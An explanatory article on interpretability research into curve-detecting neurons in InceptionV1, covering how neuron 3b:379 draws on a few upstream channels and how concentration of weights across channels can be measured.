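# Why a few upstream channels dominate a curve-detecting neuron: sparse connectivity in the early layers of vision models

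## Curve detectors and the connections that feed them

A curve detector is a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to curved lines and boundaries within one range of orientations. Curve detectors form as the network learns to label photographs, without anyone designing them. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, report them in every vision model they had explored in detail. They are convenient for studying how a network computes something because they lie only a few layers from the input, so a researcher can trace each connection back to the pixels. A researcher can also draw as many artificial curves as a test requires.

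Much of the detailed knowledge about curve detectors comes from one series of articles about one network. The series is the Circuits thread in the online journal Distill, and the network is InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The first article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), proposed studying a network as a set of features joined by weights. It defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of some features and the weighted connections between them. Curve detectors were its first example. It claimed that a curve detector depends mainly on simpler curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers, even though it also has connections to many other units.

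### How a neuron gets its input

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. It represents an image as a stack of grids of numbers, starting with one grid each for red, green and blue, and each layer computes a new stack from the one before. Each grid is called a feature map. The layer computes a feature map by applying the same small set of weights at every position, so a unit that responds to a curve in the top left corner responds to the same curve at the bottom right. "Channel", "neuron" and "unit" all refer to one feature map together with the weights that produce it. An upstream channel is a channel in an earlier layer that feeds the neuron under study.

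For neuron $k$ at image position $(x,y)$, the calculation is

$$z_k(x,y) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} W_{k,c}(i,j)\,a_c(x+i,\,y+j)$$

$$a_k(x,y) = \max(0,\; z_k(x,y))$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation map of upstream channel $c$, and $W_{k,c}$ is the kernel, the small grid of weights that links channel $c$ to neuron $k$. A 5 by 5 kernel has 25 weights, one for each position in a neighbourhood. Activity in channel $c$ at a given position excites the neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The sum runs over all kernel positions and all upstream channels, and adding the constant bias $b_k$ gives the pre-activation $z_k$. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative values of $z_k$ with zero, so the neuron fires only where $z_k$ is above zero.

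The formula adds up the upstream channels, so each channel makes a separate contribution equal to its activations times its weights. Researchers call this contribution the channel's attribution on a given image. Attribution differs from the weights because a channel with large weights adds nothing wherever its activation is zero.

### InceptionV1 and the place of 3b:379

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They built the network for that year's ImageNet competition, whose classification task is to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and is 22 layers deep, counting only layers with weights. The work on curve detectors concerns the early part of the network, which the Distill researchers divide into five layers. The sizes below come from the table of layers in the 2014 paper.

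| Layer | Channels | How the total arises |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 by 7 convolution |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1 by 1 convolution |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3 by 3 convolution |
| mixed3a | 256 | four branches: 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 |
| mixed3b | 480 | four branches: 128 + 192 + 96 + 64 |

Together they hold 1,056 neurons. That is few enough for a small group of people to look at every one.

The two "mixed" layers are Inception modules. Each module applies four branches to the same input and concatenates their output channels. One branch applies a 1 by 1 convolution, which combines the channels at each position separately. Two others apply a 3 by 3 and a 5 by 5 convolution, and the fourth pools neighbouring values before a 1 by 1 convolution. Large kernels over many channels require a lot of computation, so the designers put a 1 by 1 convolution, called a bottleneck, before the 3 by 3 and 5 by 5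 convolutions to reduce the number of channels. In the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3b, the bottleneck reduces the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32, from which the 5 by 5 convolution produces 96 channels.

All 30 curve-related units of mixed3b lie in this one branch, as Voss and colleagues found in *Branch Specialization* (2021), although the branch has only a fifth of the layer's neurons. Among them is channel 379, written 3b:379, which Cammarata and colleagues chose for their closest study. (The number itself agrees with the table. If one counts the channels from zero in the order of the branches, the 5 by 5 branch runs from 320 to 415.)

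The bottleneck complicates the question of which upstream channels matter. Strictly speaking, 3b:379 has no kernel on any channel of mixed3a. It has 32 kernels, one for each bottleneck channel, and each bottleneck channel is a mixture of all 256. To get a direct reading, the Distill authors multiply the two sets of weights together:

$$\tilde W_{k,c}(i,j) = \sum_{m=1}^{32} V_{k,m}(i,j)\,U_{m,c}$$

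In this formula, $U_{m,c}$ is the weight from mixed3a channel $c$ to bottleneck channel $m$, and $V_{k,m}$ is the 5 by 5 kernel from bottleneck channel $m$ to the curve detector. The result is one 5 by 5 grid for each of the 256 mixed3a channels, and these 6,400 numbers are the neuron's expanded weights. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) define the term more broadly, as the product of adjacent weight matrices, potentially without the non-linear steps between them. In practice, they replace each non-linear operation with the closest linear one and take gradients through the model. They prefer to skip over bottlenecks because so much information passes through so few channels there. A bottleneck channel is often polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated kinds of input, so a list of the channels with the largest weights would be hard to interpret.

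Expanded weights multiply the weights on either side of a bottleneck and ignore the ReLU between them. Szegedy and colleagues put a ReLU after every convolution, including the reductions, so a bottleneck channel with a negative total passes on nothing. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this omission and still find the product useful. Cammarata and colleagues go a little further by calling the pre-activation of the mixed3b curve detectors a linear function of mixed3a, which is exact only if one leaves out the ReLU in between. Any large weight reported between a mixed3a channel and a curve detector is therefore an approximation.

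### What 3b:379 responds to

The weights are of interest mainly because 3b:379 detects curves. Olah and colleagues describe the curve detectors of mixed3b as units that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. There are ten, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. They respond slightly more when short lines run at right angles to the curve, and when the two sides of the curve differ in colour.

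Part of the evidence comes from feature visualization, which generates examples of what a neuron, or another part of a network, responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert demonstrated the technique on this same network in *Feature Visualization* (2017). An algorithm adjusts the pixels of an image to make the chosen neuron fire more strongly. For the curve detectors, this produced a curve every time, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewarded variety among the images. This establishes a causal link between curves and firing, because whatever appears in the image is there to raise the activation. The technique reveals much less about weak firing on ordinary photographs, which makes up most of the neuron's activity.

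Across the ImageNet images, 3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases. Its average pre-activation is about −200, well below the threshold, and among the positive values larger activations become exponentially rarer. To find out what lay behind the different levels, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's response. He had sampled a fixed number of images from each band of activation, with bands 100 units wide, so the rare strong responses had a fair place in the sample. The labels were:

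- curve, for a curve in an orientation close to the neuron's own that crosses most of the image
- imperfect curve, for one that is too flat, slightly turned or broken by an angle
- opposing curve, for one that lies more than 45 degrees away
- unrelated, for an image without a curve

The labels separated cleanly by activation, with curves at the strong end and opposing curves at the most negative. But if one simply counts cases, strong firing is so rare that it disappears from the graph, and a sceptic could say that the neuron spends nearly all its active time on something other than clear curves. Cammarata and colleagues replied with a different measure. The neuron's average output is

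$$E[a] = \int_0^{\infty} a\,p(a)\,da$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability density of activation $a$. The quantity $a\,p(a)$ is then the contribution of that activation level to the expected value. It gives a strong response more importance than a weak one, in proportion to its size, which is sensible if one cares about what the neuron passes on to later layers. On this measure curves and imperfect curves make up 55%.

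Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They visualized the attribution for images in which the labeller had found no curve, and many of the visualizations showed a faint one. This supports their explanation, though perhaps less than it seems to, because each visualization consists of mixed3a features weighted by 3b:379's own weights. Those weights would tend to bring out curve-like fragments in many images, whether or not a person would agree that a curve was there. Curves therefore account for at least about half of the neuron's output, and how much more depends on what one accepts as a curve.

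Simple drawn curves raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The response depended far more on the curve's orientation than on its radius, and changes in colour and brightness made little difference. The neuron was also fragile, since barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

The ten neurons probably don't account for all the curve detection in this layer. Cammarata and colleagues noticed gaps between the orientations these neurons cover. Units that respond to two different orientations partly fill those gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later recovered additional curve features that no single neuron represents clearly. The paper links this finding to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

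### Three meanings of "sparse"

Writers on neural networks use the word "sparse" for three different properties, and a curve detector has only two of them.

Strictly speaking, a network is sparse when many of its weights are exactly zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that were trained under this constraint to obtain circuits people can read. InceptionV1 is not sparse in this sense. Every channel of mixed3a connects to every channel of the bottleneck. Szegedy and colleagues started from a theory about sparse networks, but they approximated the sparse structure with dense blocks because the hardware of the time handled irregular sparse matrices very inefficiently.

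Sparsity can also mean concentration, where a few upstream channels hold most of the total weight to a neuron, even though all 256 may have non-zero weights. Concentration is a matter of degree, and it is what people mean when they say that a few upstream channels dominate a curve detector.

Cammarata and colleagues describe the activations of curve detectors as sparse, meaning that the neurons fire at only about 10% of image positions. This is not evidence that their weights are concentrated in a few channels. A neuron with equally large weights from all 256 channels would also fire rarely if its bias were negative enough, and one with just three inputs could fire almost everywhere.

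### The large weights and the long tail

Olah and colleagues qualified their claim that a few upstream channels dominate. They called the connections from earlier curve and line detectors the "primary story" but also mentioned a "long tail of smaller connections to other features". In arguing that curve detectors really detect curves, they wrote that they saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

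A year later, in *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues explained that they generally looked at the largest weights because going through the small ones becomes impractical at some point. They asked how much the small weights might hide and answered "We don't know", but suspected it could be a good deal because polysemantic neurons are so common. They also hoped that networks without small weights would be easier to read, but considered it speculative to apply conclusions from such networks to ordinary ones.

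If researchers explain a neuron using only its largest weights, a neat explanation doesn't show that the other channels can be ignored, because those channels were left out from the start. Suppose, hypothetically, that on some image 16 upstream channels each add 10 units to a neuron's input and the remaining 240 each contribute half a unit. If the small contributions all have the same sign, they total 120 units, which is substantial next to the 160 from the large ones. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically leave about 8 units.

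Some evidence suggests that the large weights account for most of a curve detector's behavior. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the main ideas they had read off the weights to build a set of artificial curve neurons by hand. The responses of these neurons to synthetic curves approximated those of the originals across a range of radii and orientations. The algorithm they described is therefore enough to produce a curve detector, but this result doesn't establish whether InceptionV1's own curve detectors would still work without their long tail of small weights, on photographs as well as drawings.

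## Which upstream channels dominate, and what they contribute

The strongest inputs to a curve detector such as 3b:379 come from early curve detectors and line detectors in mixed3a. Early curve detectors are simpler and less selective than those in mixed3b. InceptionV1 builds them from three layers of even simpler units, whose weaknesses help explain the wiring in mixed3b.

### From edge filters to early curve detectors

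Most of the 64 units in the first layer, conv2d0, are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of alternating bands of positive and negative weights, so it responds to an edge or stripe at one angle. InceptionV1's Gabor filters look rather messy. The Distill researchers suspect that too little of the training signal reached the first layers, because the network predates batch normalization, a technique that makes deep networks easier to train. A later version of InceptionV1 with batch normalization has cleaner filters.

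A single Gabor filter is a poor edge detector. It responds to an edge with the bright side on the left, say, but not to the same edge with the bright side on the right, and a small shift in position can silence it. However, the filters nearly always come in pairs in which one has the negative of the other's weights. If $g$ is the response of one filter before the ReLU, its partner's response is $-g$, and adding the two after the ReLU gives

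$$\max(0, g) + \max(0, -g) = |g|$$

In rough terms, units in conv2d1 known as complex Gabors add up the outputs of Gabor filters so that the sum is large for an edge at the right angle, whichever side is bright. They also include filters with slightly different angles and offsets, which makes them tolerant of the edge's exact position. Since conv2d1 is a 1 by 1 convolution, it only combines outputs at the same position.

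Units begin to combine features by spatial arrangement in conv2d2, which has 3 by 3 kernels. About a quarter of the layer's units detect lines by combining edge segments laid end to end. Some detect tiny curves by combining segments that turn slightly from one position to the next. Other arrangements produce detectors for corners and diverging lines, and one for a very small circle. All these units are imprecise. For example, a line detector still fires moderately at a small curve tangent to its line.

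The curve-responding units in conv2d2 come in two types. Concentric-curve units respond to several nested arcs that face the same way. The Distill researchers believe these units help later detectors tolerate a wide range of radii. Combed-edge units respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out at right angles. Detectors for a single curve appear in mixed3a.

Geometry suggests why the network needs so many steps. A short piece of a curve is hard to tell from a straight line. On a circle with a radius of 60 pixels, an arc 20 pixels across deviates from the straight line between its ends by less than one pixel, while an arc 60 pixels across deviates by about 8 pixels. A unit that covers only a small part of the image can therefore measure a contour's angle quite well but can barely measure its curvature. A later unit has to measure curvature by comparing the angle at several places.

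### The kernel between an early and a full curve detector

The clearest example of what an upstream channel contributes is the 5 by 5 kernel in mixed3b that links an early curve detector to a full curve detector in the same orientation. Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights in it, arranged in the shape of the curve that the full detector responds to, with small negative weights or zeros around them. Each positive weight adds to the full detector's input when a short piece of curve lies at that position and runs in the right direction. They call each piece a "tangent curve". Each piece adds only a little, but the total is large when pieces line the whole arc.

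They report the same arrangement for every pair of early and full curve detectors with similar orientations. When the orientations differ slightly, the kernel is often lopsided, with stronger positive weights on the side of the arc where the early detector fits better. We would expect this from the shape of a circle, because moving a distance $s$ along an arc of radius $R$ turns the tangent by $s/R$ radians. At 20 pixels from the middle of a curve with a radius of 60 pixels, the tangent has turned by about 19 degrees, so an early detector rotated by 19 degrees from the full one should have its largest weights about 20 pixels to one side of the middle.

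The kernel from an early detector in the opposite orientation is negative at every point along the arc. An opposite curve is the same curve rotated by 180 degrees, so it bends the other way. The two curves are easy to confuse because they have the same tangent in the middle. Inhibition from the opposite detector lowers the neuron's input when the contour has the right angle but the wrong bend.

One expression covers all three kernels. Let $\theta_k$ be the full detector's preferred orientation and $\theta_c$ the early detector's. At distance $s$ along the arc, the weight is roughly

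$$w(s) \approx h\!\left(\theta_k + \frac{s}{R} - \theta_c\right)$$

where $h$ is positive for angles near zero and negative for angles near 180 degrees. When $\theta_c$ equals $\theta_k$, the weights are positive and symmetric about the middle. A small difference moves the peak to one side, and a difference of 180 degrees makes the whole arc negative. The formula is an idealization of the published kernels and not a fit to them.

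If this account is right, a straight line should have little effect on a curve detector. The line excites an early curve detector and its opposite about equally, so the positive and negative contributions should largely cancel. The photographs that bring 3b:379 close to its threshold, without much excitation or inhibition, are mostly straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves that are about 45 degrees off. The cancellation is incomplete, since the full detectors still respond to straight edges within a narrow band of angles.

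Drawn corners provide a stricter test, because a corner has two straight arms and no curve. If the neuron simply adds up pieces of tangent, each arm should excite it when lying along a tangent to its preferred curve. The Distill researchers varied the orientation and shape of the corners and plotted the response. The plot showed two separate bands of activation, one for each arm. The response was strongest where the bands met, at the corner most like the neuron's curve. As the researchers rounded the corners step by step, the peak response grew and the space between the bands filled in. These results agree closely with the reading of the weights but were obtained without looking at them. They also mean the neuron will respond to a shape that isn't a curve if enough of its pieces fit.

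### Why most of the 256 channels have little to add

Early curve detectors and line detectors make up only part of mixed3a. The layer also has units that detect colours, the absence of colour, textures, and small circles and triangles. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the Circuits thread, describes fifteen units in this layer that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other.

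Most of these channels carry little information about whether a curve of a particular orientation is present. For example, a channel that detects green regions responds about the same when the image is rotated, so its overall activity doesn't indicate whether a curve faces up or down. A large positive weight from this channel would make the curve detector fire at green things in general. Since the response of 3b:379 is largely independent of colour, any such effects must be small or cancel out.

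The number of useful inputs is still larger than two or three. Suppose mixed3a had twelve early curve detectors at 30-degree intervals. Three would lie within 30 degrees of a given orientation and three within 30 degrees of its opposite. Line detectors at several angles would also be useful, because the tangent to the curve changes along the arc. From this geometry, we would expect something like one or two dozen strong inputs out of 256, depending on how finely the earlier layer divides the angles.

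This argument makes concentrated weights plausible but not necessary, because a network can also build an oriented detector from unoriented inputs. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows that high-low frequency detectors work this way. Each has positive weights from fine-texture units on one side of its kernel and from smooth-texture units on the other, and its orientation comes entirely from this layout. In principle, the network could build a curve detector from unoriented spot detectors placed along an arc.

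High-low frequency detectors also draw on a broader mix of inputs than curve detectors do. *Visualizing Weights* lists five neurons from the previous layer that contribute to the high-frequency side, with weights from 0.93 down to 0.55, so no single neuron dominates. A curve detector probably depends on fewer types of input because mixed3a already detects pieces of curve, which are much more informative than spots would be.

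Colour and texture may still contribute. Part of the full curve detectors' slight preference for a change of colour across the curve could come through the line detectors. Olah and colleagues traced how colour-contrast units excite a line detector when the colour changes across the line, whatever the hues, and inhibit it when the colour changes along the line. A line detector's output therefore already reflects colour, and the curve detector can inherit the preference without a large weight from any colour channel. There may be direct connections too. The contribution notes in *Curve Circuits* credit Cammarata with studying how shape neurons incorporate increasingly sophisticated texture and "cosmetic" neurons over the early layers. At least some of the long tail of small weights could therefore make a minor but real contribution.

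### The same kernel, rotated

The best reason to think that these arcs are real is that they recur across the whole family of curve detectors, each time rotated to match the neuron's orientation. A single arc would be weaker evidence, because a person who looks at enough grids of 25 numbers will eventually see an arc in one of them.

Olah and colleagues call this property equivariance. A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

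$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

For the curve detectors, $x$ is an image, $g$ is a rotation, and $f(x)$ is the list of ten activations at one position. Rotating the image moves the activity from one detector in the list to the next. This works only approximately, because the ten orientations are not evenly spaced. The corresponding rule for the weights is

$$W_{T(k),\,T(c)}(T p) = W_{k,c}(p)$$

where $T$ is a rotation, $p$ is a position in the kernel, and $T(k)$ and $T(c)$ are the rotated versions of the two units. In words, if both units turn by the same angle, the kernel between them turns by that angle too.

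InceptionV1's design does not enforce this rule. Convolution builds in symmetry under shifts, but no such constraint links a detector for upward curves to one for downward curves. Their weights are separate parameters, which training could have set quite differently.

Olah and colleagues showed the pattern using four full curve detectors about 90 degrees apart and the four early detectors with matching orientations, which gives 16 kernels. The four kernels between matching orientations were excitatory, and the other twelve were inhibitory. The spatial layout of the weights also rotated from one detector to the next. Rotations of 90 degrees make this comparison easier because they map a 5 by 5 grid exactly onto itself. At other angles, the rotated weights fall between grid positions, so even a regular family would look less tidy.

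If the sign of each kernel were random, with plus and minus equally likely, this arrangement of 16 signs would turn up about once in 65,000 tries. The authors say they picked these detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, which weakens the evidence, but probably not by much, because a family of ten contains very few sets of four at right angles to choose from. The more serious limitation is that the other detectors may follow the pattern less neatly. The authors warn that one unit in a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception.

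As a further check, the authors trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 with rotational symmetry built in. Half of its neurons had to exist in 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. They did not tune the model, and its accuracy was very poor, but it still learned curve detectors and counterparts of several other families of rotated features. They had predicted this from their analysis of the ordinary network, so it supports their claim that the curve family is one feature in many orientations. The result is weaker evidence about the wiring, because a model could build curve detectors from different inputs.

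The recurrence makes it very unlikely that the large weights are accidents of training, but the small weights may not be accidents either. A small weight from a texture channel might also recur in all ten detectors, rotated to match each detector's orientation, which would be good evidence that it has a function. The curve diagrams in the equivariance article show only the connections between curve detectors, so they don't show whether this happens.

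### Echoes

The Distill researchers plotted each curve detector's response to drawn curves in every direction. The early detectors, in conv2d2 and mixed3a, had a main range of preferred orientations and a weaker one about 180 degrees away, which the researchers call an echo. The full curve detectors in mixed3b lack this flaw.

An echo is a natural mistake for a unit that can measure the angle of a contour better than its bend, because a curve and its opposite have the same angle in the middle. The inhibition from opposing detectors would remove it. Suppose that an early detector responds with strength 1 to its own curve and 0.3 to the opposite one, and that its opposite number does the reverse. A later neuron that adds the first detector and subtracts half of the second gets these inputs:

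| Curve in the image | From the matching detector | From the opposing detector, times −0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred orientation | 1.0 | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| Opposite orientation | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The ReLU turns the −0.2 into zero, so the echo disappears, though the inhibition also slightly weakens the main response. The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores where in the kernel each weight lies, but any inhibition stronger than the echo gives the same result. On this account, the early detectors with the largest negative weights are as much a part of the curve detector as those with the largest positive ones. A list of only the strongest excitatory inputs would omit the inhibition that makes the neuron selective.

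*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) instead describes the ambiguity with Fourier harmonics. As a curve in the image turns through a full circle, the network's representation of it traces a closed loop, which the paper splits into components that repeat once, twice or more often per turn. The second harmonic repeats twice, so it has the same value for a curve and the same curve rotated 180 degrees. The paper links this harmonic to some families of curve-responding neurons in InceptionV1 that repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360.

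Rotating the $n$th harmonic by 180 degrees multiplies it by $(-1)^n$, so inhibition that subtracts the opposite detector's response with equal weight doubles the first harmonic and cancels the second. Weaker inhibition cancels only part of the second harmonic, but that can still be enough once the ReLU removes the negative values.

### Combing

Curve detectors slightly prefer short lines at right angles to the curve, pointing inwards or outwards, a preference that seems to have little to do with curves. The Distill researchers call this combing because the lines look like the teeth of a comb in feature visualizations. It occurs in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. It may also occur in animals, since a team that ran a similar procedure on a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex found that a round shape with lines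 sticking outwards was one of the most effective stimuli.

Combing has several possible explanations, and the researchers don't strongly favour any of them. Many curved objects have lines at right angles to their edges, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing might help later units detect fur. A perpendicular line may also contrast more with the curve than a plain background does, since its direction is as different as possible from the curve's.

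It could also be a side effect of how the network builds the detector. A line or curve detector has to tell a single strong line from a repeating texture of parallel lines, and it seems to do so partly through weak inhibition from parallel lines beside the tangent. Direct inhibition has no natural limit, so a dense texture could overwhelm everything else. The network can limit it by using units that respond to perpendicular lines. In conv2d1, lines at right angles to an edge detector's preferred direction inhibit it, so parallel texture beside the curve reduces the activity of units tuned to the perpendicular direction. If the curve detector receives a positive weight $v$ from such a unit, the contribution is

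$$v \cdot \max(0,\; q - p)$$

where $q$ is everything that excites the perpendicular unit and $p$ is the inhibition from parallel texture. More texture can reduce this contribution to zero but no further. The network gets limited inhibition without a special unit for the purpose, and the price is that real perpendicular lines raise $q$ and so excite the curve detector.

No experiment has yet shown which of these explanations is correct. If the last one is, some of the positive weights that help a curve detector detect curves come from channels that respond to the wrong direction altogether. A researcher who kept only the inputs that look like pieces of the curve would discard those weights.

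## How concentration across channels is measured

Testing whether a few upstream channels dominate 3b:379 involves comparing 256 kernels with 25 weights each. A researcher has to reduce each kernel to one number and then measure how unequal the 256 numbers are. There are several reasonable ways to do each step, and they can give very different answers for the same neuron.

### One number per channel

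The Distill researchers ranked a neuron's inputs by the L2 norm of the kernel, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights:

$$n_c = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde W_{k,c}(i,j)^2}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the amount a channel adds to or subtracts from the neuron's input is at most its kernel norm $n_c$ times the norm of its activations in the 5 by 5 neighbourhood the kernel covers. Ranking channels by kernel norm alone therefore treats them as if they all fired equally strongly.

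The norm also doesn't depend on the sign of the weights, which suits a curve detector because the detector relies on inhibition as well as excitation. Nor does it depend on their position, so an arc of weights has the same norm as the same weights scattered over the grid. A few strong weights produce a larger norm than many weak ones with the same total. For example, a kernel with five weights of 2 and a kernel with twenty weights of 1 both have a norm of about 4.5, but if the upstream channel is equally active everywhere, the second kernel passes on twice as much.

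A researcher could skip this step and measure all 6,400 weights together. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) did this in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* for neurons connected directly to image pixels, because they wanted to know whether each neuron's weights had gathered in one small region. For a curve detector, measuring all the weights together would mix up concentration across channels with concentration across positions. For example, the same ten channels would give 50 equal weights if each had them at five points along an arc, but 250 if each had them at all 25 positions.

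### From 256 numbers to one

The simplest measure is the number of channels with nonzero weights, but it is almost useless for InceptionV1, where many weights are small but not zero. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object that such a count treats a minute value the same as a large one, and that noise makes it useless. Counting only values above a threshold helps, but the result then depends on the threshold. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, applied a threshold to the 3 by 3 kernels of 647 trained vision models. On average, 12% of a layer's kernels had only near-zero weights, and in 56.5% of the layers fewer than 1% did. So in most of these layers, nearly every channel is connected to nearly every neuron, even if some kernels have much larger weights than others.

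The most direct measure of dominance is the share held by the top $k$ channels. Let $x_c$ be the size of channel $c$, either its norm $n_c$ or its squared norm $n_c^2$, and sort the $N$ values from smallest to largest as $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(N)}$. The share is

$$S_k = \frac{\sum_{r=N-k+1}^{N} x_{(r)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} x_{(r)}}$$

The share of the total held by the top $k$ channels is easy to explain, but it requires choosing $k$ and doesn't show how that share is divided among them. One very large channel and nine modest ones can have the same combined share as ten equal channels.

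The participation ratio avoids the choice of $k$:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_c x_c\right)^2}{\sum_c x_c^2}$$

The participation ratio works as an effective number of channels. If $m$ channels are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $m$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out that if one of the $m$ then shrinks a little, the ratio drops to between $m-1$ and $m$, which makes it a softer version of a count. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, gives an example in which ten dimensions carry a signal but two of them account for 95% of it, and describes the effective dimensionality as close to two. If those two dimensions carry equal amounts and the other eight split the remaining 5% equally, the participation ratio is 2.2.

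Many papers use the inverse instead. For a neuron with weights $w_i$, Ingrosso and Goldt calculate

$$IPR = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

which physicists use to tell whether a quantum state sits in one place or spreads out. This is one divided by the participation ratio of the squared weights, so a high value means strong concentration. It is easy to miss that the squaring has already happened.

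The Gini coefficient comes from the study of unequal wealth. Plot the cumulative share of the total weight against the share of channels, starting with the weakest. If all channels are equal, the plot is a straight diagonal line, and otherwise it sags below the diagonal. The coefficient is twice the area between the two:

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{r=1}^{N} \frac{x_{(r)}}{\sum_c x_c}\cdot\frac{N-r+\tfrac12}{N}$$

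Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six criteria, most of them borrowed from economics. For example, multiplying every value by the same factor should not change the measure, moving some of the total from a large value to a smaller one should reduce it, and adding zeros should increase it. Only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria. Another criterion is that duplicating the whole set should not change the measure, so ten strong channels out of 256 and twenty out of 512 get the same Gini coefficient. This is sensible for comparing layers of different sizes, but a researcher can't use the coefficient to determine how many channels to examine.

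Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, defined a measure that runs from 0, when all values are equal, to 1, when only one is not zero:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \sum_c |x_c| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_c x_c^2}}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

It failed only the duplication test. The fraction inside the formula is the square root of the participation ratio, so

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \sqrt{PR}}{\sqrt{N}-1}$$

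For a fixed number of channels, the two measures contain the same information, so reporting both does not provide independent pieces of evidence.

The inverse participation ratio performed worse in the tests. Hurley and Rickard's counterexample has three values, 0.3, 1 and 2. Moving 0.01 from the middle value to the smallest makes the set more equal, but the measure rises slightly, as if the set had become more concentrated. This happens because the measure squares the values, and the transfer reduces the sum of the squares, which increases the largest value's share of that sum. The effect is small, but it means a slight change in the measure doesn't always match the direction of the change in concentration.

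### The same neuron, diffuse and sparse

Suppose a hypothetical neuron has 256 upstream channels, of which 10 have kernels of norm 10 and 246 have kernels of norm 1. The norms add up to $100 + 246 = 346$, and the squared norms to $1{,}000 + 246 = 1{,}246$.

| Measure | Using norms | Using squared norms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 10 channels | 29% | 80% |
| Participation ratio | 96 | 15.5 |
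| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Hoyer's measure | 0.41 | 0.80 |

Ten of this neuron's 256 input channels hold 80% of its weight if each channel's weight is squared, but only 29% if it is not. Squaring also lowers the participation ratio from $346^2/1{,}246 \approx 96$ to $1{,}246^2/100{,}246 \approx 15.5$. It turns a tenfold difference between channels into a hundredfold one, so it nearly always makes a neuron look sparser.

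If the channels vary independently and with equal strength, the variances of their contributions add up, and each variance is proportional to the square of the weight, so the squared norms measure how much of the variation in the neuron's input comes from each channel. If the small contributions add up instead of cancelling, the plain norms are more relevant, and the 246 weak channels outweigh the ten strong ones by 246 to 100. Reporting only the squared norms means assuming that the weak channels mostly cancel out, which is part of what a sceptic would dispute.

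A different effective number pays more attention to the tail. Divide each $x_c$ by the total to get its share $p_c$, and compute

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\Big)$$

This is the exponential of the entropy, and like the participation ratio it equals $m$ for $m$ equal channels. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, compares both kinds of measure and notes that entropy is more sensitive to a heavy tail. For the invented neuron, the exponential of the entropy is 31 on squared norms, twice the participation ratio, and 178 on plain norms. Both measures are valid, but the participation ratio tends to make the long tail look less important.

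### How much concentration would arise by chance?

Some channels will have larger weights than others even in an untrained network, so a top-ten share is only meaningful when compared with the share that random weights would give.

Suppose every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and each kernel has $d$ weights. Then $n_c^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, whose density we can call $f_d$. Let $t$ be the value that 10 out of 256 kernels exceed, or 3.9% of them. Their share of the total squared weight is roughly

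$$\frac{1}{d}\int_t^\infty x\,f_d(x)\,dx = \int_t^\infty f_{d+2}(x)\,dx = P\big(\chi^2_{d+2} > t\big)$$

because $x f_d(x) = d\,f_{d+2}(x)$. For 5 by 5 kernels, $d$ is 25 and $t$ is about 38.7, which gives a share of just under 7%. For 1 by 1 kernels, $d$ is 1 and $t$ is about 4.26, which gives 23%. The effective number of channels follows from the mean and variance of the same distribution:

$$PR \approx N\,\frac{d}{d+2}$$

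| Random kernels | Top 10 of 256, share of squared norm | Participation ratio of squared norms | Gini coefficient of squared norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 23% | 85 | 0.63 |
| 3 by 3 | 9% | 210 | 0.26 |
| 5 by 5 | 7% | 237 | 0.16 |

Kernel size affects measured concentration because a norm combines all the weights in a kernel. In a 5 by 5 kernel of random weights, the large and small ones average out, so the norms vary by only about 14% around their mean. In a 1 by 1 kernel, the norm depends on a single weight, and the spread is about 76%. In the raw figures, a 1 by 1 layer would therefore look much more concentrated than a 5 by 5 layer even if both were pure noise.

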